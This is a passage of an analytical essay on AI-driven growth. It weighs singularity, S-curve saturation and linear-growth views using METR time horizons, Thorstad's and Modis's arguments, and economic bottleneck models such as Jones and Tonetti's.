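
For example, suppose that each round improves A by 20% and the first takes six months, so A initially grows at a rate of 44% a year. If each round is 10% shorter than the one before, the first 17 rounds take 50 months and raise A 22-fold, and the next round takes one month. If rounds kept getting shorter at this rate, A would reach a singularity ten months later. If a round can't take less than a month, A instead grows almost ninefold a year until it nears the ceiling.

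The faster exponential phase requires each round of improvement to bring the same percentage gain, which Ord considers plausible but doesn't derive from data. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, the percentage gain falls from round to round and growth slows well before any ceiling. Shorter rounds could also each add less, because they leave less time for experiments.

### How much training times could shrink

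Training a leading model took about three months in 2025. If that time stayed fixed, it would limit how often new generations could arrive, but Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought have considered AI systems that make training itself faster. Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates what developers would give up by shortening training. If better software halves the computing power needed to train a model, a company can train an equally good model in half the time, provided the work can run in parallel. This uses up one doubling of efficiency that could have gone towards a better model.

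Davidson's rough median estimate is that, without retraining, software efficiency must double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. With retraining, it must double six times, so progress still accelerates, but more slowly. This assumes that training times shrink gradually as AI takes over research. If AI suddenly automates all the research while training runs are still long, retraining causes a much longer delay. The table gives the months until efficiency becomes infinite in a simple model that starts with software progress about ten times as fast as in 2025.

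| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

A company can also repeatedly improve an existing model without training a new one, by giving it better tools and instructions, running it more efficiently or perhaps giving it a little extra training. These changes take effect much sooner, and Davidson notes that large improvements of this kind could allow a very fast explosion.

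The reply convincingly answers the claim that three-month training runs make acceleration impossible. It is weaker against Ord's theorem, because Davidson's equations include no minimum generation time. Cutting a training run from 100 days to one day would take a hundredfold gain in efficiency, and the next hundredfold gain would cut it only to about 15 minutes. Experiments and safety tests also take time. Generation times could therefore fall far enough to make the super-exponential phase long and steep, and still have a minimum.

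### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Ord asks what kind of growth self-improving AI could produce. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that it will produce extreme growth at all. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, defines the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, creating a fundamental break in history. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence and attacks the assumption that growth will then stay fast enough for long enough. He gives five reasons for doubt:

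- **Burden of proof.** Sustained growth at such rates is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
- **Harder ideas.** Research productivity falls over time. American drug approvals, for instance, fell from over forty per billion dollars of research in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, after inflation.
- **Bottlenecks.** If a tenth of a process resists being sped up, the whole can become at most ten times faster.
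- **Physical limits.** Energy, capital and the laws of physics restrict how far hardware can improve.
- **Weak returns to computing power.** The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent.

Thorstad then examines two defences of the hypothesis. The first comes from David Chalmers, also a philosopher, who argued that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing was only slightly more able than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. It may also show only that Turing was unusually good at design, since many equally intelligent people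 designed no computers.

Nick Bostrom's model assumes that AI becomes easier to improve in proportion to its intelligence, which leads to thousandfold growth within 17.9 months and infinity at 18. Bostrom based this assumption on the steady doubling of computer capacity, which he thought had required roughly constant research effort. But the effort behind better chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which suggests that improvement was getting harder. This is Thorstad's most damaging reply, because correcting the assumption about effort removes Bostrom's reason for expecting hyperbolic growth.

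### Thorstad's arguments in the light of 2026

Later evidence has weakened the argument from weak returns more than the others. Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a measure of performance that consistently grows exponentially, and the time horizon now looks like one. The evaluation group METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Also, chess ratings, one of his examples of linear progress, are logarithms of a quantity that grows exponentially. He can still object that a time horizon doesn't measure general intelligence.

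Those who predict a singularity also have less left to prove than they did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Google DeepMind, however, reported no significant speed-up of its own in October. A doubled pace at one company is evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, but it falls far short of showing that growth can be sustained over several orders of magnitude.

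Estimates of r, which account for ideas getting harder to find, fall on both sides of the threshold for acceleration, so this difficulty alone doesn't show whether growth will accelerate. Physical limits on hardware matter less in the early stages of a software feedback loop than Thorstad suggests, though they still rule out endless growth.

The bottleneck argument has held up best. In Epoch AI's October test, two models fell far short of a training method that people had invented. The minimum generation time is another bottleneck, which Thorstad didn't consider. Whitfill and Wu could not establish whether AI researchers can make up for scarce computing power. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* says that once AI surpasses people, there will be no human work of higher quality to learn from. It predicts that AI will produce better data itself, so the lack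 of better human data would slow an explosion but not stop it. Thorstad's argument is likewise a better reason to expect slower growth than to rule out a large speed-up.

Ord's mathematics supports Thorstad's complaint that Chalmers generalises from one point on a curve. Whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the whole path, so measurements over a limited period can neither confirm a singularity nor rule it out. This also applies to sceptics such as Thorstad, who in 2024 thought the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". The evidence since then doesn't support that much confidence.

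The hypothesis as he defines it can hold without a singularity. The loop with one-month rounds never reaches one, yet it passes a thousandfold improvement in just over four years.

Thorstad argues that slower growth would weaken the case that AI could cause human extinction, because rivals and governments would have more time to respond. Ord, however, thinks progress could be dangerously fast even if the growth curve keeps its shape. If AI made research a steady ten times faster, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

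## Saturation: progress as an S-curve

Most people who expect an explosion in technology also expect it to stop at some ceiling. Those who expect an S-curve think the ceiling is too close for an explosion to happen. They see the rapid growth of the last two centuries as the lower half of a logistic curve, and think the upper half, where growth slows, is about to begin or has already begun.

### Growth in nature

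The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis makes the broadest version of this claim. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) starts from the logistic equation, which biologists use to model rabbits in a fenced field and doctors use to model epidemics. Modis concludes that, apart from explosions, everything that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve.

An exponential that matches the start of an S-curve rises increasingly above it as the S-curve approaches its ceiling. The exponential is 15% higher when the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, and twice as high at the midpoint. Modis treats a 15% gap as the point where nobody could confuse the two. A trend that still looks exponential should therefore have at least a sevenfold increase ahead of it.

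He also argues that the remaining increase can't be much larger than that. In his view, a process can't seriously affect society until it has reached about 10% of its final size. American oil production, for example, had reached about 7% of its eventual total in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses. If the trends behind a supposed singularity are already changing society, they can grow at most about fourteenfold, which is far too little to produce one.

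This second step is the weak one, because the logistic equation doesn't link a process's impact to its distance from the ceiling. Computers were already changing offices and factories in 1990, when Intel's leading processor had about 1.2 million transistors. Apple's largest chip in 2022 had 114 billion, nearly 100,000 times as many. Modis expected transistor counts to rise less than eightfold from their 2012 level before flattening in the late 2020s. His latest example was an Intel processor with 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's chip had 37 times as many within ten years, or 18 times as many if we count only one of its two joined pieces of silicon.

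His other forecasts have a mixed record. At a time when many people feared far worse, an S-curve fitted to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths, and later data confirmed it. But Modis expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% of people to a ceiling of 33% in ten years. By 2024, about two-thirds of the world's population was online. He had allowed for a second wave of growth, but only after roughly a decade of slow progress.

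### Estimating a ceiling from below

The early part of an S-curve contains very little information about where the curve will level off. Suppose a technology starts at a level of 1 and would double every year if nothing held it back. The table shows its level without a ceiling and with two different ceilings.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3.99 | 3.88 |
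| 3 | 8 | 7.94 | 7.48 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 24.4 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91.2 |

One ceiling is ten times as high as the other, but after three years the two curves are only 6% apart. If the true ceiling is 100, a forecaster who measures the level perfectly in year 3 gets the right ceiling from the equation. A measurement that is 5% too low gives a ceiling of 55, one that is 5% too high gives about 370, and one that is 7% too high gives no ceiling at all. In year 7, just after the midpoint, the same 5% errors give ceilings of 91 and 109. These figures assume that the forecaster already knows the underlying growth rate, which in practice also has to be estimated from the data.

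In Modis's own work, changing the starting date of the data changes the projected ceiling on world population more than a hundredfold. The S-curve he fitted to twentieth-century population flattens during the twenty-first century. Another, fitted to population since the time of Christ, rises to 1.75 trillion people by the year 2700, and he puts the uncertainty of that ceiling at up to 75% either way.

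### The singularity as a turning point

A hyperbola might seem to be the opposite of an S-curve, but some of those who find hyperbolas in history expect a slowdown. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, uses the turning points that Modis collected and Kurzweil replotted, which run from the Big Bang to the sequencing of the human genome. The number of turning points per year closely follows

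2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. This equation accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the series, compared with 28% for an exponential. A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gives a singularity in 2027.

Andrey Korotayev expects those years to be an inflection point, after which global change slows down for the long term, rather than a time when change becomes infinitely fast. His main evidence is that world population and output stopped growing hyperbolically around 1973. He also cites studies that find a slowdown in science and technology.

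The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because such lists favour recent events. If the gaps between remembered events are proportional to how long ago the events happened, the list will follow a hyperbola with a singularity near the date it was compiled. Modis admits that the whole acceleration could be such an illusion. The slowdown since 1973 is better evidence for a turning point, and it doesn't depend on the hyperbola.

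Modis used the same list to forecast the next two turning points. His S-curve put them in 2033 and 2078, while his exponential fit put them in 2009 and 2015. In 2012 he saw no candidate for the 2009 turning point, which he took as support for the S-curve. Someone might now propose the AI systems of the 2020s as a turning point, well ahead of 2033, but that claim can't be settled without a rule for what counts as one.

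### Limits to the economy

Physical limits are a firmer reason to expect a ceiling. Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that if the world economy kept growing by 2% a year, it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Energy would limit growth sooner. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would match the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

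Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, concludes that growth must eventually stagnate, explode or collapse. He doesn't consider stagnation the most likely outcome, because growth has accelerated over most of history. The limits he gives for growth would also allow an explosion, since an economy could double every year for about 250 years before reaching them, or every month for about 20 years.

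A more immediate argument is that growth rates have already peaked. The world economy grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s and by about 3% in the 2010s. It has doubled roughly three times since 1960, whereas in earlier history three doublings brought faster growth. Many machines also have little room left for improvement. Large electric motors and power lines are already about 90% efficient, and messages have travelled at close to the speed of light since the telegraph. The economist Robert Gordon has argued that many of the great American inventions between 1870 and 1970 brought improvements of this kind, which could happen only once.

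Other technologies are far from their limits. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, a perfect heat pump would deliver about 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, while current ones deliver about four. A typical field turns only about 0.1% of its sunlight into food. Slower population growth also explains much of the fall in world economic growth. The 1960s peak in growth is therefore good evidence that the old sources of growth have weakened, but weak evidence of what a new source, such as automated research, could do.

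### When one technology replaces another

Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves but argues that a new technology takes over when the old one levels off. Computing moved from electrical relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits, and its overall growth continued through every change.

Such a sequence can also end. Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines. It puts the limit of the last generation at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. The record stayed there because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

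For the stacked curves to keep accelerating, each new technology has to arrive before the last one stops improving, and the growth rate has to rise from one to the next. Suppose the first technology improves performance tenfold in ten years, or 26% a year, and each successor reaches its limit in 20% less time than the one before. If every technology brings a tenfold gain, growth rises to 33% a year in the second stage and 43% in the third. But if the gains shrink to fivefold and then 2.5-fold, growth falls to 22% and then 15%, even though new technologies are arriving faster.

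Modis's answer to Kurzweil is that the small S-curves together form a larger one that also levels off. In his model, each small curve lasts longer than the one before it until the midpoint of the large curve, and shorter after that. Because Windows Vista lasted only 57% as long as Windows XP, he inferred that the technology of Windows would be 69% to 80% exhausted by 2012. But Kurzweil would also expect product lives to shorten if progress were accelerating. Telling saturation from acceleration requires knowing how much each new product improved on the last.

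### Ceilings that could apply to AI

Ord lists several points at which AI capability might stop rising. Training data could limit particular skills, since recorded information leaves out much of what people know, especially knowledge they can't put into words or that depends on a specific setting. That would hold back some kinds of work while others continued to improve.

Algorithms have a limit too. The best possible neural network might be far less intelligent than some other design using the same computing power. Gains from a single method within neural networks can also run out. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, estimated that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Growth showed no sign of slowing by November, when METR's latest doubling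 time was 3.6 months, still equivalent to tenfold a year.

The best silicon chip design may fall far short of what physics allows. Transistors can't be smaller than an atom, and electrons start leaking through them before they get that small. Other kinds of hardware could go further, but someone would have to develop them. Energy sets a much higher limit. The Sun is one of some 200 billion stars in the galaxy, but the resources of a civilisation spreading outwards could grow only in proportion to the cube of time, which is slower than any exponential.

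Intelligence itself may have an upper limit. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game from a hopeless position, and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. Ord adds that progress might stall well below all these limits because of a flaw in the AI system that started it.

Modis thinks computers will fall at least 25 orders of magnitude short of the 10⁵⁰ calculations per second that Kurzweil forecast, mostly because people won't want that much computing power, just as nobody now asks for thinner pocket calculators. That could still allow up to 10²⁵ calculations per second, the equivalent of ten billion human brains at a common rough estimate of 10¹⁵ per brain.

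A ceiling that high would not prevent an explosion. The equation

dA/dt = 0.03A²(1 − A/1000)

combines hyperbolic growth with a ceiling of 1,000. Starting from 1, A takes 30 years to reach 10 and another three to reach 100. It then goes from 100 to 900 in a little over five months before levelling off. The result is an S-curve, but the people living through those five months would experience it as an explosion. The real disagreement is therefore about how high the ceiling is and how fast A approaches it.

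### A forecast of a plateau in 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) directly tested whether AI capability follows an S-curve, using METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had found that the horizon doubled every seven months and that an S-curve fitted to the data would have its midpoint far in the future. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted in February 2026 had its midpoint on 6 June 2025, eight months earlier.

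They also fitted a model that separates a language model's basic ability from what it gains through training to reason step by step before answering, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Each component follows its own S-curve, and the reasoning gain multiplies the basic ability. The midpoint was 21 November 2024 for basic ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off.

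Ge and colleagues prove that multiplying S-curves can produce what looks like steady exponential growth. With three equal components whose midpoints are evenly spaced, the growth rate starts at three times that of a single component. It falls to about twice the single rate when the first component levels off, then to about the single rate, and finally to zero. Growth continues only if a breakthrough adds another component, and the same condition applies to Kurzweil's stacked curves.

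The midpoints give rough heights for the two forecast plateaus. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. GPT-5, released two months after the single curve's midpoint, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, so that curve's ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. For the two-part model, METR's seven-month doubling implies a horizon of roughly five to seven hours in July 2026. The reasoning component could at most double from its midpoint, which would put the plateau at perhaps ten to fifteen hours, or somewhat higher if basic ability still had much to add.

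Later models passed both levels. *How to game the METR plot* gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the same month as the last model in the data. Its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon more than twice as long. By November 2026, METR estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models.

These figures don't all come from the same test. METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in early 2026, and the 27 hours comes from a newer and harder set. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But 27 hours is about six times the ceiling of the single curve, and a change of tasks is unlikely to explain that gap. The two-part model has done better because it allowed for rapid growth until the summer of 2026, but there is no sign yet of the plateau it predicts either.

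Part of the problem was how Ge and colleagues fitted the single curve. They minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised the squared error in the horizon's logarithm. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes. Missing a three-hour horizon by 10%, or 18 minutes, adds 324 to the squared error, while predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4 adds only 16. The latest few models therefore almost entirely determined the curve. Its average error was about 5 minutes, against 18 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because the two methods minimise different errors.

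Their stated aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They were right that a good fit to past data can't establish which curve comes next. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reached a similar conclusion after fitting four shapes, including an S-curve. But the models released since then count heavily against their other conclusion, that growth was "plateauing or possibly linear". Forecasters without an S-curve in mind also underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee reports that predictions made in mid-January for the whole of 2026 looked much too conservative within weeks.

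Both sides agree that reasoning is important. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well several curves predicted data that had not been used to fit them. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, which it attributes to reasoning models. If reasoning is a one-off gain, the acceleration will fade, though later than Ge and colleagues expect. If other methods of similar value follow, successive S-curves will keep raising capabilities.

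Alexander offers a rule of thumb for anyone who can't predict such breakthroughs. A trend of unknown cause should continue, at the median, for about as long as it has already lasted. If the current era of AI began in 2019, the trend should last another seven years from 2026, with a 22% chance of ending within two. But the estimate depends on the starting date. If the trend began with o1-preview in September 2024, it was about 20 months old when Alexander wrote in May 2026, and the chance of it ending within two years rises to about 55%.

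### Benchmarks that reach their maximum

Many graphs of AI progress show S-curves because most benchmarks have a maximum score. For example, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a model's chance of completing a task depends on the ratio of its time horizon to the task's length. In the simplest version of METR's formula, a model with a horizon of h hours completes a share h/(h + 1) of one-hour tasks, which approaches 1 as h grows.

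If the horizon doubled every four months and never slowed down, the score on a benchmark made up only of one-hour tasks would change as follows.

| Months | Time horizon | Score on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 20% |
| 8 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 16 | 4 hours | 80% |
| 24 | 16 hours | 94% |
| 32 | 64 hours | 98% |

The score follows a logistic curve exactly, although the horizon grows exponentially throughout. After month 8, the gains in successive eight-month periods are 30, 14 and 4 percentage points. A benchmark of eight-hour tasks would show the same curve a year later. The date of the midpoint therefore depends on which tasks the designers chose, and the ceiling is 100% whatever the model's ability. Mistakes in the answer key can lower the ceiling. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect system scores about 95%.

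The time horizon has no maximum, but a set of tasks can be too easy to measure it. Ord notes that the tasks METR was using in the summer of 2026 took people at most 16 hours. Once a model completes nearly all of them, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of failures and becomes very uncertain. A real plateau would also be hard to detect with these tasks. A model whose horizon stayed at 16 hours would keep scoring 94% on the one-hour tasks, only four points below a model with a 64-hour horizon, and distinguishing the two clearly would require longer tasks.

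## Linear progress and bottlenecks

Linear growth slows in percentage terms without approaching a ceiling. People who expect it make two separate claims. They say that productivity has risen in a straight line in the past, and that some slow step limits how much anyone can add in a year, however fast everything else improves. Neither claim implies the other, because productivity could have risen linearly for reasons that AI removes, and a slow step might start to matter only once AI has sped up the rest.

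### Productivity as a straight line

Economists usually assume that total factor productivity grows by a roughly constant percentage each year. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) tests this against growth by a constant amount. With American productivity set at 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That was a 2.45% gain in the first year, but only about 1.2% forty years later, when productivity had doubled. Philippon concludes that American productivity never slowed down after the war, and that economists were wrong to expect exponential growth.

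Both curves fit past data about equally well, so Philippon judges them by their forecasts. A straight line fitted to productivity from 1947 to 1983 comes close when extended to 2019, while an exponential ends up far too high. Philippon repeats the test with data for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, estimating the recent trend each year and projecting it ten years ahead. The straight line has smaller errors in every country, and the exponential's typical error is 30% to 60% larger. Even Taiwan's fivefold rise in productivity between 1955 and 2017 was nearly linear.

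Not every slowdown disappears when measured this way. After 1990, the yearly gains in the euro area and Japan fell by more than half.

Linear productivity growth can roughly resemble the steady 1.9% annual growth of American output per person since 1870, because output per person also depends on capital. Better technology makes more equipment worth buying, so if capital earns a third of all income, output per worker eventually rises with productivity to the power of 1.5. Output per worker then curves upwards, though less than an exponential. Over 130 years of American data, a quadratic curve fits output per person slightly better than an exponential, which misses the latest figures by about 13%.

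### Rare changes of slope

The straight line extends back only to the last jump in the yearly gain. Philippon finds such jumps around 1650 and 1830 in Britain, and around 1930 in the United States. In the table, productivity in each country is scaled to equal 1 in 1890.

| Period | Country | Gain per year | Gain as a share of the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | Britain | 0.0014 | 0.35% |
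| 1830–1914 | Britain | 0.0058 | 0.8% |
| 1890–1933 | United States | 0.017 | 1.7% |
| 1933–2019 | United States | 0.057 | 3.3% |

The British figures are rougher, because Philippon had to estimate productivity from income per person. Longer working hours may explain part of the change around 1650. He attributes the jump in the 1930s to the large-scale use of electricity and the combustion engine, decades after their invention.

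Philippon also sketches a model in which each year has a 0.5% to 1% chance of starting a new era. Within an era, technology grows by a constant amount each year, proportional to its level when the era began. Growth is therefore linear within an era but exponential on average over many eras, because each era multiplies technology by a factor that doesn't depend on its starting level. If the yearly gain is 1.5% of the starting level and an era lasts 100 years, technology rises 2.5-fold per era, or about 0.9% a year.

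The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* calls the twentieth-century evidence compelling but the model incomplete. Growth has sped up over the very long run, so jumps should have become larger and more frequent, which a constant chance of a jump doesn't explain. It also asks why computers have not caused a jump, or whether they still will. AI might cause one too. Philippon thought exponential growth in services was almost impossible "short of a true AI revolution".

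### A century of constant gains

By 2020, American private-sector productivity had reached about 3 on a scale where 1947 is 1, and was rising by 0.027 a year. Philippon calculates that if these gains continue and the population stays constant, output in 2060 will be 1.6 times its 2020 level. Exponential growth would double it.

Extending the same calculation to 2120 puts output per person at 2.6 times its 2020 level on the linear path, less than half the 6.0 times on the exponential path that is usually assumed. On the linear path, annual growth falls from about 1.35% to 0.7% over the century, but the absolute yearly gain is 38% larger at the end than at the start because of the extra capital.

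### The dispute over the evidence

*Report likelihood ratios*, a 2022 reply on the forum LessWrong, compares how probable the data are under each model, arguing that forecast errors don't show how strongly the evidence favours one curve. It finds that the data on American productivity since 1954 are about 50 times as probable under the linear model.

Most of that advantage comes from how the models treat shocks rather than from the trend. Productivity growth has become steadier in percentage terms since 1954. The linear model predicts this because shocks of constant size become smaller percentages as productivity rises, whereas a simple exponential model predicts constant percentage shocks. When both models allow the size of shocks to change over time, the advantage drops from 50 to 1.56. If the two models were considered equally likely beforehand, the linear model would then have a 61% chance.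 On British data going back to the Middle Ages, an exponential model with the same break dates did much better than the linear one, although according to the post, a fitting error could explain a difference this large.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, made a similar comparison with data up to 2022. (This Jones is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve, not the Charles Jones of the growth law.) They initially gave the linear model only a 10% chance, then updated it according to how well each model forecast American productivity ten years ahead. The weight on the linear model stayed near 10% until about the 1970s and then rose to almost 100%. It still ended at almost 100% when the size of shocks could change three times, which partly answers the LessWrong objection. Forecasts by professional economists also resembled the straight line.

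The two tests differ partly because the LessWrong post judged predictions one year ahead, where random shocks hide most of the trend. Ten-year forecasts reveal more of it, but they overlap, so one disappointing decade counts several times. Callum Jones and colleagues also could not reject a curve that bends upwards more gently than an exponential. There is therefore good evidence that American productivity since the war has grown more slowly than exponentially, but weaker evidence that it has followed an exact straight line.

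Progress can be exactly linear even if nothing caps the yearly gain. Philippon mentions an explanation, based on work by Charles Jones, in which researchers try new combinations at random and only the best one matters. If better combinations are exponentially rarer, each doubling of the total number tried improves the best by the same amount. Progress is then linear as long as the total grows exponentially. If AI raised the growth of that total from 5% to 50% a year, the line would become about eight times as steep.

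### The bottleneck formula

The claim about a cap starts from the way tasks combine. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks, with output X, and only people can do the other half, with output Z. Economists often write total output as

Y = [½X^((σ−1)/σ) + ½Z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks. The lower it is, the harder it is to make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. As σ approaches zero, output equals whichever of X and Z is smaller. At σ = ½ the formula reduces to

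Y = 2/(1/X + 1/Z)

If X and Z both start at 1, so does Y. A tenfold increase in X raises Y to 1.82, and a hundredfold increase raises it to 1.98. Even if AI lets X, its half of the tasks, grow without limit, output at most doubles. The table shows total output for other values of σ, with Z still at 1.

| Output of the AI half | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
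| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.55 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 4.46 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | 8 | Unlimited |

In these figures, the output of the human half stays fixed. If people did all the work before, those whose tasks AI takes over can move to the other half and double its output. The limits then double as well, to 2.7, 4 and 16 for the three lower values of σ, though retraining would take time.

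Once everyone has moved, further growth depends entirely on what happens to the human tasks:

| Human tasks | Long-run path of output per person |
|---|---|
| Never improve | Levels off |
| Improve by the same amount each year | Linear |
| Improve by 0.5% a year | Exponential, at 0.5% a year |
| Shrink in number by a fixed percentage each year | Exponential, at a rate set by the pace of automation |
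| Run out at a definite date | Can become hyperbolic |

So a bottleneck produces linear growth only if the slow tasks themselves improve linearly.

### Weak links in the American economy

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this kind of model to AI in 2017. They found that bottlenecks could restrain growth even after extensive automation, but that growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research. In newer work, Charles Jones calls the slow tasks "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports his observation that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive.

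*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how much output would rise if productivity in some tasks became unlimited. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, and with σ at ½, making everything that software does free would raise output by only about 2%. If AI did the same for cognitive work worth a third of output, output would rise by just under a fifth at σ = 0.3, by 50% at σ = ½ and more than threefold at σ = 0.75. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 in their main results. They hold the output of all other tasks fixed, so these gains exclude any benefit from workers changing jobs.

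To simulate the future, they first estimated how automation had contributed to past growth. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took over each one, a method they call "heroic". By this estimate, people did 67% of tasks in the private economy in 1950 and 19% in 2023. Machines also improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

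In the simulations, automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for research that makes more automation possible. Machines improve either at the historical rate for the whole private economy or at the rate for the computer industry.

| Pace of machine improvement | Tasks that only people can do | Long-run growth of income per person |
|---|---|---|
| Private economy | 3% remain for ever | 0.5% a year |
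| Private economy | Dwindle but never run out | 19% a year |
| Private economy | Run out at a definite date | Explodes |
| Computer industry | 3% remain for ever | 0.5% a year |
| Computer industry | Dwindle but never run out | Explodes |
| Computer industry | Run out at a definite date | Explodes |

None of the six paths is linear. The first three are almost identical for 75 years. Growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. At the computer industry's pace, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

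The 19% long-run growth rate is sensitive to its assumptions. It depends on the population growing by 1% a year forever, and with a constant population the same equation gives a long-run growth rate of zero. It also depends on a measure of feedback estimated at 0.95. Growth explodes if this measure is above 1, so a small error in the estimates could change the outcome completely. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its finding that growth accelerates slowly at first is more reliable than its long-run rates.

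### How fast automation must remove the slowest task

The usual reply is that AI won't stop at half of all tasks. Once the slowest task limits output, companies have every reason to automate it, and then the next one. The formula shows how quickly they would have to do so. If neither people nor machines improve at any task, investment keeps pace, and machines take over a share x of the remaining human tasks each year, output per person grows at about

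g = x/(1 − σ)

Growth comes from people concentrating on fewer and fewer tasks. With σ = 0.3, it requires the following pace, calculated with annual compounding:

| Growth of output per person | Remaining human tasks automated each year | Today's human tasks left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4% | 76% |
| 10% | 6.5% | 26% |
| 30% | 17% | 2.5% |

Jones and Tonetti put the historical pace of automation at about 1.7% a year, so 30% growth would require automation to be about ten times as fast. Any constant pace gives only exponential growth. A singularity requires automation to keep speeding up or to reach the last task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation speeds itself up, and the threshold for an explosion under their approximate formula is a starting pace of about 1.75% a year, barely above the historical figure. But even at a starting pace of 4%, the explosion takes about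 40 years.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues instead that the vast majority of weak links must be removed before growth accelerates, and that people still have to decide, for example, which hypothesis to test. The two sides could agree on the formula and still disagree about x. Faster progress on tasks that AI already does well adds little to growth, so measuring how quickly AI spreads to new kinds of work, including physical work, would settle the question.

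### Steps that take physical time

Some steps would stay slow even if AI did all the thinking. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years. If developing a drug takes four years of design and paperwork and six years of trials, AI that does the first part instantly shortens the process from ten years to six.

A six-year wait for trial results delays new drugs but doesn't limit how many arrive each year. If companies start ten times as many trials, they get ten times as many results six years later. A shortage of capacity, such as too few volunteers, does limit the number. Suppose each trial needs 3,000 volunteers and 300,000 people volunteer each year. Companies can then run 100 trials a year, however many promising drugs AI designs. If one in ten drugs now succeeds, better designs could raise the number of new drugs from 10 a year to at most 100.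 After that, the total number of drugs would grow linearly until more people volunteered or each trial needed fewer of them.

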